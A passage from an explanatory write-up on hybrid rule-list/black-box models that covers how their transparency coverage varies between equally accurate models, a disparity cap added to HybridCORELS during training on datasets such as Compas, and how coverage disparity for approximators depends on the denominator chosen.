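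For all four methods, arbitrariness was generally low when either the rules or the black box decided nearly everything, and much higher in between. An applicant might therefore get an explanation from one model but not from another, equally accurate one, depending only on which records were in the training sample.

The figures probably overstate the role of chance somewhat. Each transparency range is wide enough that a model with 30% coverage and one with 45% count as alternatives. Some people get a readable decision only from the second model because its designer chose higher coverage, not by chance. The researchers also note that resampling finds only some of the good models, so the results are estimates.

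### Limiting the disparity during training

The researchers then added a cap on disparity to both versions of HybridCORELS. Whenever the search finds a rule list that would be the best so far, it checks the coverage of each group in the training data. If the difference between the highest and lowest coverage exceeds the cap, the search rejects that list as the final answer and continues.

With a cap of 0.05, disparity on the test data was much lower and varied less between models on all three datasets. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the rule lists became only slightly longer. On Compas, with gender as the protected attribute, accuracy barely changed even with a cap of 0.01. Evidently, many rule lists have similar accuracy, and some of these have much lower disparity than others.

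The cap also often made the predictions more equal, although the search did not optimize for this. Among the most transparent Compas models whose black box was trained first, tightening the cap from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the average difference in recall between men and women from about 0.25 to 0.18. The improvement was smaller or inconsistent in other cases.

Arbitrariness stayed about the same, as we should expect from a cap on group averages. For example, two rule lists could each cover half of the men and half of the women, but opposite halves. Both would have a disparity of zero, but every person's coverage would depend on which list the bank uses. The researchers describe this as an open problem, because arbitrariness is a property of a set of models and training produces only one at a time.

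The cap also protects only the groups the designer names. A list that covers all young women and all older men, but nobody else, can have equal coverage by gender and by age while leaving out every young man. A rule that gives everyone the same answer satisfies any cap, so a low disparity is a good sign only if accuracy is also acceptable. The researchers did not add the cap to hybrid rule sets, the method with lower coverage for African-American defendants.

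### Do approximators have the same problem?

All four methods in these experiments use rules, and nobody has yet shown the same disparities for approximators. Brassart and Simon do not report coverage by group, although Adult and Compas both record sex and race. An approximator could favor one group, since it can learn from the same features as a rule list.

The disparity between groups would also depend on the denominator. Suppose the bank approves 40% of men and 20% of women, and the approximator covers three quarters of the approvals in each group. It then covers 30% of all decisions about men and 15% of those about women, a disparity of 0.15. If coverage is measured as a share of approvals instead, the disparity is zero. Both figures are useful. The 0.15 arises because the bank refuses more women and an approximator can't cover refusals. Training the approximator to cover more of the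 women's approvals would therefore reduce the disparity without addressing the difference in approval rates.
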